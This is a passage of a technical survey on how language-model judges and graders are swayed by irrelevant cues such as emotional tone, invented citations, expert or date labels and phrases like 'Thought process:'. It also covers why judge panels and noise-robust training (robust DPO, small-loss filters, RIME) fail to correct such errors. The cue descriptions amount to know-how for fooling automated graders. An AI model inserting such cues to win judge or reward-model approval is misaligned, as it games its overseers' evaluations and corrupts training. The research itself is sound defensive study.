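When the better answer has an emotional tone, every decision model and every 2026 language model grades fewer than half of the pairs correctly. A citation has the same effect on all of them except Clef Flash, a decision model. Most labels on these pairs favour the worse answer, so a reward model that can detect the cue learns the wrong preference. Padding also causes errors, but most verdicts are still correct.

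These figures are averages over many pairs. Some emotional rewrites changed the verdicts of almost all the judges, while others changed almost none, so the wrong labels are concentrated on certain answers.

The reversal would not show up in overall accuracy. If citations appeared equally often on better and worse answers, the median 2026 language model would choose the better answer in 60% of pairs with citations, compared with 67% of pairs without them. If a benchmark placed citations only on worse answers, the model's accuracy would rise by 22 points.

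The two strongest effects are the least certain to be errors. In the tone test, the two original answers differ mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite may also damage. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so marking them down may be sound judgment. Lukassen and colleagues say that settling this would require both human judgments of the same rewrites and tests with real citations.

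A claimed majority is a more clearly irrelevant cue, and it has a smaller effect. The 2026 language models still choose the better answer in about 63% to 75% of pairs. Three decision models, Kev, Perplexity Decider and Clef, do so in just under half.

Many cues move a judge's score without changing its verdict. When an identical prompt is repeated, the median decision model's probability changes by only 0.003. Tone, a citation in the worse answer, a claimed majority and a reversed order each move the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict in 19% to 24% of all prompts. These shifts matter if a developer uses the probability as a reward.

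Verdicts that change are mostly close calls. In nine of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were a tone, which reversed about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and a citation on the better answer, which reversed 14%.

### Labels for source, date and author

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels that resemble the line "checked by an expert". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the researchers added a sentence that attributed each text to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

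The verdict shift rate is defined as the share of verdicts that change, but the reported figures are net shifts. With factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", and in 44% when the labels were swapped. This is a shift of 18 points, so GPT-4o chose the answer labelled "expert" in 59% of comparisons overall. For dates, the shift was 30 points, so the answer dated 2025 was chosen in 65% of comparisons.

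| Labels | GPT-4o: factual answers, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash: factual answers, stories |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30, 16 | 16, 4 |
| Human over language model | 4, 16 | 6, 22 |
| Human over unknown | 7, 14 | 3, 6 |

The study did not repeat identical prompts. It set the models' temperature to zero so they would always pick the most probable next word, but this doesn't remove all variation. At the same setting, GPT-4o changed 4.6% of its verdicts on repeated prompts from the set that Lukassen and colleagues used for their citation test. At that rate, the net shift over 100 pairs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Shifts of 18 and 30 points are far too large for this variation to explain, but it could explain shifts of 3 or 4 points.

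If two answers are equally good and the one with a given label wins 59% of the time, the label adds 0.36 points to that answer's score under the Bradley–Terry model. If it wins 65% of the time, the label adds 0.62. An effect of this size changes the result when the answers are close in quality, but not when one is clearly better.

Older and smaller judges can react much more strongly. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. When the judges compared stories, the date shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and an "educated" label shifted Qwen3-235B's by 74. Claude 3 Haiku therefore chose whichever story was dated 2025 in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, so one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs was wrong. Gender labels shifted choices by between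 −6 and +4 points, and ethnicity labels had similarly small effects in both directions.

The judges also wrote a short reason for each verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, they never mentioned a label in these reasons. In the later study, most judges rarely or never mentioned one, but the rate varied widely. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons and the date in 57%. On stories, it mentioned education in only 13%, even though its choices shifted by 74 points.

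Mentioning a label in the reasons also doesn't show that the label mattered. Gemma 3 27B referred to ethnicity in 25% of its reasons on factual questions but had no net shift, so reading the reasons can't replace swapping the labels.

Lukassen and colleagues found that 2026 language models responded only weakly to the names of famous models. This does not contradict the results of the label studies, because Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges and their prompt included an instruction not to favour certain names, which the prompt in the label studies did not.

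### Context that favours neither verdict

Other irrelevant context has had little effect on accuracy. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen judges whether users' requests were safe. Some requests contained new slang or local references, and the judges received an explanation of them. When the explanation belonged to a different request, the judges' F1 score, which both missed unsafe requests and false alarms lower, barely changed.

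Three differences in design help explain the contrast with the label studies. An expert label favors one of two answers, whereas an explanation of someone else's slang favors neither "safe" nor "unsafe". The safety judges also classified one request at a time instead of choosing between two answers of similar quality. Finally, they had strong tendencies from training. Even when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" for a set of multilingual prompts, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15%.

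The third difference is the measure. An F1 score can stay the same when verdicts change in opposite directions. On the multilingual prompts, judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts when they received extra context, so almost 30% could have changed. Alloula and colleagues report how often verdicts changed but don't subtract a chance rate.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues found many such changes in *It's Not What the Image Shows* (September 2026). They gave thirteen judges 200 sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", and asked them to rate how figurative or literal the phrase was on a four-label scale. The judges saw the sentence without an image, with an image of the meaning used in the sentence, or with an image of the opposite meaning. The instructions were to decide from the sentence alone.

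A matching image changed 20.5% of labels and a misleading one changed 19.4%. As a control, deleting the instruction to ignore the image while keeping the image changed 11.6%. This control measures the effect of editing the prompt rather than how often labels change by chance, because it did not repeat an identical prompt. Still, every judge changed more labels because of an image than because of the edit.

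The changes did not follow what the images showed. When a judge gave different labels for the two images, only 37% of the differences were towards the meaning in the misleading image. Even when the researchers chose, for each judge and sentence type, the prompt that made the judge follow the images most, 23 of the 26 average differences between the two images had intervals that included zero. Agreement with human annotators was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one.

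This instability affects training more like random noise than like a cue-driven error. The images changed which sentences a judge got wrong, but a model trained on the judge's labels would be unlikely to learn to link a picture with a particular label. An agreement score doesn't reveal this instability or the reversals that citations cause, though a model would learn a false rule only from the reversals.

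### Testing labels that already exist

Repeat-and-swap testing requires access to the grader. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) devised a test that works on a finished data set and needs only the labels and an estimate of the flip rates. They applied it to Clothing1M, whose labels come from sellers' descriptions on shopping websites rather than from paid graders.

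Under class-conditional noise, the errors have no connection with the picture once the true class is fixed. A classifier that sees only the picture can therefore do no better at predicting the noisy label than to identify the true class and guess its most common label. Its error on new noisy labels is at least

1 − Σ_p w_p · max_q M_pq

where w_p is the share of images in class p, and M_pq is the probability that such an image gets label q. If a trained network does better than this minimum, it must have learned something about the errors from the pictures.

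If the label noise in Clothing1M were class-conditional, the minimum expected error in predicting the noisy labels would be 38.2%. Chen and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 of the images and tested it on the rest, where its error was only 16.1%. Under class-conditional noise, the probability of a gap this large would be below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

The same test would detect the cue-driven grader in our example. If its errors were class-conditional noise with the same average flip rates, no classifier could predict its verdicts with an error below 13.2%, but a classifier that uses the line has an error of 5.2%.

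The tiny probability accounts only for chance in the held-out labels. The calculation treats the flip rates as known, although the researchers estimated the class shares from a much smaller set of about 14,000 corrected labels and took the flip rates from the data set's original paper. Photographs from the same listing in both halves of the data could also have made the labels easier to predict. A gap of 22 percentage points is large enough to tolerate some error of this kind. But the test can't identify the responsible feature, which may be an irrelevant cue or something that makes the garment hard to classify.

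Experiments that vary the cue can separate these explanations for human graders too. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), cited by Lukassen and colleagues, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as language models. In the image study, Omar and colleagues also had two groups of three people label the sentences. In the group that knew only the guidelines, agreement was 8 points lower with misleading images than with matching ones, but the 95% interval runs from 6 points higher to 22 points lower. The group that knew the purpose of the study showed almost no difference. Nobody labelled the same sentence twice, so we don't know how often people would change a label by chance, and with 50 sentences per condition the study could detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

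## Why more data and more votes can leave the error in place

Collecting more labels or adding more graders reduces random variation in the verdicts, but it may not correct the errors a grader makes in response to a cue. If the cue makes most verdicts on certain answers wrong, more labels make the model more confident in the wrong verdict. Adding graders who respond to the same cue makes the majority wrong more often.

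### Variance and bias

An estimate based on labels can miss the truth in two ways. Its variance measures how much it would change with a different sample of labels. Its bias is the gap that remains after averaging over all possible samples. In the grading example, wrong answers with the line "checked by an expert" should never pass, but the grader passes 90% of them. If a model estimates their pass rate from n labels, then

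expected squared error = bias² + variance = 0.90² + (0.90 × 0.10)/n

In a set of 1,000 labels, 100 are for such answers, which gives an estimate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. In a set of a million labels, 100,000 are for such answers, and the standard error falls to about 0.001. The variance falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bias is still 0.90. This is why the number of labels does not appear in the irreducible term of Zhu and colleagues' lower bound.

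A model with very few labels might learn the correct verdict on these answers by luck. If it follows the majority of its labels, it learns the correct verdict, a fail, 10% of the time with one label, 2.8% with three and 0.09% with nine. More labels still help with the other 900 answers in every 1,000, where the usual verdict is correct.

### Graders who share the cue

Suppose three graders judge each answer and the majority verdict becomes the label. All three have the error rates of the grader in the example, and they err independently once the answer and the presence of the line are fixed. If each errs with probability e, the majority errs with probability

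3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.90 this is 97.2%, and for e = 0.05 it is 0.7%.

| | One grader | Three graders | Nine graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes, wrong answers with the line | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| False passes, wrong answers without the line | 5% | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| Overall error | 13.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Overall error if all errors were independent | 13.2% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Verdicts on which two such panels agree | 90.2% | 98.3% | 99.98% |

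Voting removes the random errors, which would have averaged out in training anyway, and makes the cue-driven errors more consistent. As more graders vote, the overall error rate approaches 10%, the share of answers that are wrong and contain the line. A model trained on the panel's labels makes the same 100 permanent errors per 1,000 answers as one trained on a single grader's labels, although it needs fewer labels to learn to grade the other answers correctly.

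Agreement between panels rises at the same time, so a designer who measures quality by agreement would see a large improvement. As with a single grader, the flawed model scores higher than a perfect one when accuracy is measured against the panel's own verdicts. With nine graders, the flawed model would appear 99.99% accurate and the perfect one 90%.

The result changes if the graders respond to different cues. If the line sways only one of the three, and the other two pass 5% of wrong answers with or without it, the panel passes 8.8% of the wrong answers that contain it, so the model learns to fail them. If the line sways two of the three, the panel passes 82%, and the error is permanent again.

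Different cues can also coincide. Suppose each of the three graders responds to a different cue, and each cue appears independently in a fifth of answers. Then 10.4% of wrong answers contain at least two of the cues, and the model learns to pass those answers. The permanent error is 5.2% of all answers, about half of what a single shared cue causes.

A stricter voting rule can help even when all the graders share the cue. If an answer needs seven passes out of seven, wrong answers with the line pass only 48% of the time, so the model learns to fail them. The rule also fails 30% of right answers without the line, but these errors are random and average out. The 48% figure assumes that each grader independently fails 10% of the wrong answers with the line. If all seven graders fail the same ones, requiring seven passes is no stricter than using one grader.

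### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters, as long as that number is kept odd, and approaches 1.

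The second part follows from the law of large numbers. As voters are added, the share of correct votes approaches the probability p that any one voter is right. The majority of a large enough group is therefore almost always right if p is above one half and almost always wrong if p is below it. For wrong answers with the line, p is 0.10.

Voters who never influence one another can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that affect several votes at once, including shared evidence, shared concepts, and conditions unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, gives the example of birdsong (a cue, in the terms used here) that makes judges optimistic about a guilty defendant's innocence.

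Dietrich argues that common causes put the theorem's two premises in conflict. Over a broad range of cases, judges may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. Holding the common causes fixed makes the errors independent, but in misleading cases the judges may be right less than half the time. In the grading example, each grader is right 86.8% of the time across all answers, but the errors are not independent. Once the answer's quality and the presence of the line are fixed, the errors are independent, but the graders are right only 10% of the time on one group of answers.

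An observer usually can't tell from the votes which situation applies. If nearly every grader passes an answer, Dietrich's argument implies only that the graders' probability of being right about it is close to 1 or close to 0.

### Effective votes

A formula from survey sampling, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses the loss from correlation as a number of votes. If k graders have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, the number of effective votes is

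n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ̄)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent graders whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. For a panel of k graders, it equals k if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if their errors are identical. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/φ̄, where φ̄ is the average correlation between graders' errors. If that correlation is 0.5, no panel provides more than two effective votes.

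In the grading example, two graders both err on 8.3% of answers, compared with 0.132² = 1.7% if their errors were independent. The correlation is

(0.083 − 0.017) / (0.132 × 0.868) = 0.57

Three graders therefore provide 1.4 effective votes and nine provide 1.6. No number of graders provides more than about 1.7.

### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used items from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item, and took the most common human label as the true one. He drew 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI collections, split equally between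 low, medium and high annotator disagreement.

On the main collection, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The first five provided 1.96, so the last four added only 0.22. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

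To measure how much the correlation lowers accuracy, Kohli simulated judges who made the same kinds of errors at the same rates as the real judges, but independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for some items being harder for every judge. A majority vote of the simulated judges was about 94% accurate, compared with 72.0% for the real panel.

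| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better of two explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

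Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that people find easy may be hard for language models.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness in the judges' output hardly affected the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than between them. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

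Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three ChaosNLI collections. The estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from the 100 on each item, so it treats annotators as interchangeable. The comparison with language models also favours people because the true label is whatever most annotators chose, so a mistake shared by most of them counts as correct.

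Some of the panel's errors are also debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of annotators chose the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

### Repeated votes and more accurate judges

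Errors are even more strongly correlated when one judge is asked several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling the same model repeatedly. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs of answers, the correlation between votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kish's formula, five votes are equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, differences small enough to be due to chance.

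Yang and colleagues also tested a formula that lets the probability of a correct vote vary from item to item, with a spread that matches the measured correlation. Its typical error in predicting jury accuracy on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for a formula that assumes independence. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

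Better judges may not solve the problem, because although they make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors may be ones that other models also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company and, even after accounting for shared developers, for pairs of more accurate models.

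### What better aggregation can recover

A panel can still be more accurate than its average judge. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was 72.0% accurate on MNLI, while its judges averaged 67.5%. The best judge matched or beat the panel on every data set, but identifying that judge requires true labels. A designer without them may reasonably prefer a panel to a judge chosen at random.

Weighting the votes added little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates both the true labels and each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap to the independent prediction. Weighting judges by their accuracy, measured on true labels, gave 72.2% on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI.

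Kohli concludes that no weighting can turn the equivalent of about two independent votes into three. This leaves open how accurate other methods could be, because the pattern of agreement can itself carry information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, in which the first and third nearly always vote alike on wrong answers. When the second and third vote "right" and the first votes "wrong", a method that assumes independence gives the answer a 97% chance of being right. The correct figure is 4%, because this pattern of votes is very rare among right answers.

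They also prove that the loss can persist with any number of judges. In their model, each judge is right more often than not, but nearly all the judges give the wrong verdict on some right answers. A method that assumes independence misclassifies those answers even with infinitely many judges. A rule based on how strongly the judges agree, whichever way they vote, makes almost no errors, because in this model judges agree strongly only on right answers. In tests with six real judges, their method reached 90% accuracy on whether a passage answers a question, compared with 80% for a majority vote. It reached 79% on toxic comments and 68% on summaries, compared with 69% and 60% for a majority vote.

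*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) targets shared cues more directly. It treats the judges' scores as the result of an unobserved quality factor and unobserved confounders, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates these factors from how the scores vary together, then weights the judges by how strongly they respond to quality. The researchers tested it on twelve data sets with 11 to 20 small language models of up to 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest error on all six data sets that use numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error compared with majority voting was 26.8%, and on that data set its error was 9% lower than with averaging.

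One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the other six, which use classifications or preferences. But the choice of version matters. On SHP, a set of preferences between online replies, one version was 69.5% accurate and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

Zhao and colleagues also tested cues that sway most of the judges. Adding a fake citation to an answer changed the combined score by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale under majority voting, 0.33 under averaging and 0.23 under CARE. In another test, every answer was wrong but contained text known to fool judges. Majority voting passed 67% of the answers with the phrase "Thought process:", and CARE passed none. With "Step by step", CARE reduced false passes from 57% to 39%.

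By default, CARE labels as quality the factor that accounts for the most shared variation in the scores. If a cue influences the judges more than quality does, CARE labels the cue as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the label against a small set of human ratings. Their proof for numerical scores also requires the judges to respond to quality and to the confounders in different patterns. In the grading example, every grader responds to both in the same way, so CARE cannot use the scores to separate them.

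Outcomes known independently of the judges provide better information. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 language models using weights learned from 160 already resolved questions. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than every individual model and every simple average. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, whereas a designer who wants to learn such weights for graders has to pay for true labels.

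### Correlated errors without a shared cue

Judges can make correlated errors without responding to the same cue. They may find the same items hard, have learned the same false belief from similar training data, or favour the same label. Kohli's panel chose "contradiction" for 26 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, although that was the true label for only 16.5% of items. The judges may favour that label in general, react to certain wording, or read the task more strictly than the annotators did. Kim and colleagues' models may have often chosen the same wrong option because one wrong option on each question was more plausible than the others.

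The number of effective votes also doesn't show whether more votes will help. Suppose nine graders, like the teaching assistant with poor eyesight, each misgrade 40% of untidy pages and 5% of tidy ones, and half the pages are untidy. Their errors have a correlation of 0.18, which gives 3.7 effective votes. But voting still reduces errors on both kinds of page, because each grader is right more often than not on both. A majority of nine errs on 27% of untidy pages, and that rate approaches zero as the number of graders grows.

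If the line appears in only 2% of answers, the correlation among the graders who respond to it falls to 0.13, and nine of them provide 4.4 effective votes. By this measure the second panel is better, but its majority still passes the wrong answers that contain the line, however many graders join it.

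## Why noise-robust training gives little protection

If more votes don't fix the wrong labels, a designer can change how the model trains on them. Robust losses, loss corrections and small-loss filters can undo much of the damage from random flips. But they usually depend on most verdicts being correct for each kind of answer, and most verdicts on wrong answers with the line "checked by an expert" are incorrect.

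The table shows the score that a flexible model gives these answers after training on unlimited labels from the grader in the example. The correct score is 0.

| Training method | Score for wrong answers with the line |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 |
| Class-conditional correction with the exact average error rates | 0.92 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 |
| Small-loss filtering after the model has learned the cue | 1 |
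| Correction with the exact error rates for answers with the line | 0 |

### Corrections and robust losses

Class-conditional correction uses the grader's average false-pass rate of 22% and false-fail rate of 4.4%. Even if the designer knows both exactly, the corrected probability that a wrong answer with the line is right is

(0.90 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22 − 0.044) = 0.92

The correction subtracts the false passes that an average wrong answer receives, but wrong answers with the line receive about four times as many. It works well on all other answers. Forward correction, which keeps scores between 0 and 1, gives wrong answers without the line a score of 0 and right answers a score of at least 0.99. The corrected model misjudges the same 100 answers as the uncorrected model and no others.

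Training with mean absolute error makes the model more confident in the mistake. It pushes each score to the extreme that matches most of its labels, so these answers score 1, whereas cross-entropy would give them 0.90. With random flips, the same property pushes the score to the correct extreme.

The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* describes filtering, which doesn't assume that the noise is independent of an item's features, as more promising. But it also says that filters can do considerably worse on instance-dependent noise than on symmetric noise.

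### Filtering before and after the model learns the cue

A small-loss filter discards or relabels the examples that the current model fits worst. Its effect on wrong answers with the line depends on what the model has learned when the filter is applied.

| What the model has learned | Score | Loss on the 90 wrong labels | Loss on the 10 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise right answers, but not the line | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
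| To recognise the line, but not right answers | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

In the first case, a filter that discards every label with a loss above 1 removes all 132 wrong labels and no correct ones. The only labels left on wrong answers with the line are the 10 fails, so further training teaches the model to reject those answers.

Once the model has learned both, the same filter discards 52 labels. It removes the 42 errors that don't follow the cue, but also the 10 correct "fail" labels on wrong answers with the line. Every remaining label on those answers is a "pass", and the score rises from 0.90 to 1.

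Some filters discard a fixed share of labels, equal to the estimated error rate. At 13.2%, the filter has to remove these 52 labels and then the 80 with the next-highest losses, which are all false passes with the line. This doesn't help, because the 10 labels left for these answers are still all passes.

Reversing the same 132 labels would help, since it would leave 80 fails and 20 passes. But this works only because these false passes have a slightly higher loss (0.11) than correct labels on answers without the line (0.05). If the grader passed 97% of wrong answers with the line rather than 90%, the false passes would have the lower loss, and the filter would reverse correct labels instead.

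Filtering therefore works only if the model learns what makes an answer right before it learns the cue. A cue that is a fixed line of text is probably easier to learn than how to judge an answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, language models quickly learned errors tied to the length of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues observed that, under instance-dependent noise, an image classifier's output for the true label can rise and fall for a while before the classifier memorises the wrong label. Their method, SEAL, uses this by averaging the classifier's predictions for each image over all of training, then training a new network on the averages. In the grading example, suppose the score for wrong answers with the line starts at 0.22 and jumps to 0.90 when the model learns the cue. The average stays below 0.5 only if the jump comes at least 59% of the way through training.

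*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) points out that researchers developed such filters for noise that doesn't depend on features, and that the filters still train with cross-entropy, which cannot guarantee that the network avoids fitting the noise.

### Robust DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For answers A and B to the same prompt, it defines a margin

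d = λ · [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer A, π₀(A) is that probability before this training, and λ is a positive constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of A by a larger factor than the probability of B. DPO uses the margin in place of the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, so σ(d) is the predicted probability that a grader prefers A. The loss is −ln σ(d) if the label favours A and −ln σ(−d) if it favours B.

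Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects this loss for random flips with a known rate ε. For a label that favours A, the loss becomes

[(1 − ε) · (−ln σ(d)) − ε · (−ln σ(−d))] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO is backward correction with the same flip rate in both directions. *When Human Preferences Flip* compares how hard each label pushes the margin d under DPO and robust DPO. The push is 1 − σ(d) under DPO, and robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.18 for a flip rate ε of 13.2%.

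Suppose A is worse than B but contains the line, and the grader prefers A in 90% of such pairs. The designer knows that 13.2% of all the grader's verdicts are wrong and treats these errors as random flips. Ordinary DPO settles at σ(d) = 0.90, a margin of 2.2. The pushes under robust DPO would balance at

σ(d) = (0.90 − 0.132) / (1 − 0.264) = 1.04

If 13.2% of labels were random flips, even a unanimous preference would show up in only 86.8% of labels, so the correction treats 90% as stronger than unanimous. No margin gives a probability above 1, so the average training update always favours A, the worse answer. The margin grows for as long as training continues, and the predicted preference for A approaches certainty.

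Conservative DPO, another variant, changes the sign between the two terms to a plus and drops the division. The model ends up less confident than under ordinary DPO, but it still prefers the worse answer with probability 0.132 + 0.736 × 0.90 = 79%.

### Robust methods on images

Robust methods still work under some kinds of feature-dependent noise. Oyen and colleagues tested several of these methods on their artificial data and on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CleanLab removes examples whose labels it estimates to be wrong. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other to train on. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels. Symmetric cross-entropy is a noise-robust loss function.

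On the artificial data, CleanLab and Co-Teaching both raised accuracy when 10% of labels were wrong. At higher rates CleanLab had little effect, and Co-Teaching did worse than training without any protection.

For the photographs, the researchers measured how close each image was to the visual average of its class and of similar classes. They used these distances to choose which labels to flip, targeting images far from any boundary between classes. The table gives accuracy on clean labels when each wrong label went to the most similar class.

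| Data set, wrong labels | No protection | CleanLab | MixUp | Co-Teaching | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 76.9% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 59.9% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 64.0% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 35.9% | 32.1% | 41.8% | 28.8% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 53.8% | 51.7% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 37.2% | 33.4% | 47.7% | 35.7% | 32.4% |

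With 20% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, all four methods raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. They averaged 87.9%, almost the same as the 88.1% they reached with an equal share of class-dependent flips. With 40% of labels wrong, they averaged 74.3%, compared with 71.6% for class-dependent flips. On CIFAR-100, only MixUp helped at both noise rates.

The results on CIFAR-10 probably reflect how widely the flips were spread. If the chance of a flip changes gradually from image to image, the correct label can remain the most common one for most images, which gives the methods a correct majority to work from. When 60% of the labels were flipped, three of the four methods did worse than training without protection.

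### RIME and preferences about robot movements

Li, Kethireddy and Das ran the most varied test of a filter on preference data in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They trained simulated robots with RIME, a 2024 method that learns a reward model from noisy comparisons of movement sequences. RIME accepts a label if its KL divergence from the reward model's prediction is small, and reverses labels that it classifies as wrong. For a definite label, this divergence equals the cross-entropy loss, so RIME is a small-loss filter that also relabels.

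A scripted teacher preferred whichever sequence had the higher true reward. The researchers reversed 10% to 40% of its labels, at random or according to one of several rules (structured noise). On three walking and running tasks, they compared eight types of structured noise with random flips at the same rate. At 10% noise, structured noise led to a lower final return in 83% of the 24 comparisons. The share was 46% at 20% noise, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On three robot-arm tasks, structured noise was also worse in all 15 comparisons at 10% noise.

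The table gives the average final return with 30% of labels reversed. Higher is better, but the robot-arm task, Button Press, is on a different scale from the others.

| Task | Random flips | Flips where the reward model is least certain | Flips on similar sequences | Flips tied to the size of forces or movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 498 | 517 | 625 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 182 | 381 | 440 |
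| Quadruped | 313 | 195 | 214 | 216 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 865 | 1,306 | 3,477 |

Flipping labels where the reward model was least certain did the most damage overall. With 40% of labels reversed, these flips reduced HalfCheetah's return to 2, compared with 309 for random flips. A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions has little information for detecting these flips. Flips chosen by combining uncertainty with similarity or force were often even harder to handle.

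Label flips tied to forces or movements were easier for RIME to handle than random ones in several tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect that pairs with large forces tend to have wrong labels. This rule is the closest to a cue in the grading example, so its results are evidence against the claim that a visible pattern always defeats a filter, but they are inconsistent. With 40% of labels reversed, the return on Button Press was 2,907, compared with 1,238 for random flips, while the return on HalfCheetah was only 114, compared with 309 for random flips.

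Individual comparisons are uncertain because each average comes from only five runs. On the walking and running tasks in the table, the standard deviation across runs ranged from about 70 to 230 points.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME did not achieve the best return in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss the best return in 75% of cases, so only the HalfCheetah result suggests that the filter does harm. On Quadruped, RIME was often far better. With 10% random flips, it reached a return of 575, compared with 268 for PEBBLE, which has no filter.

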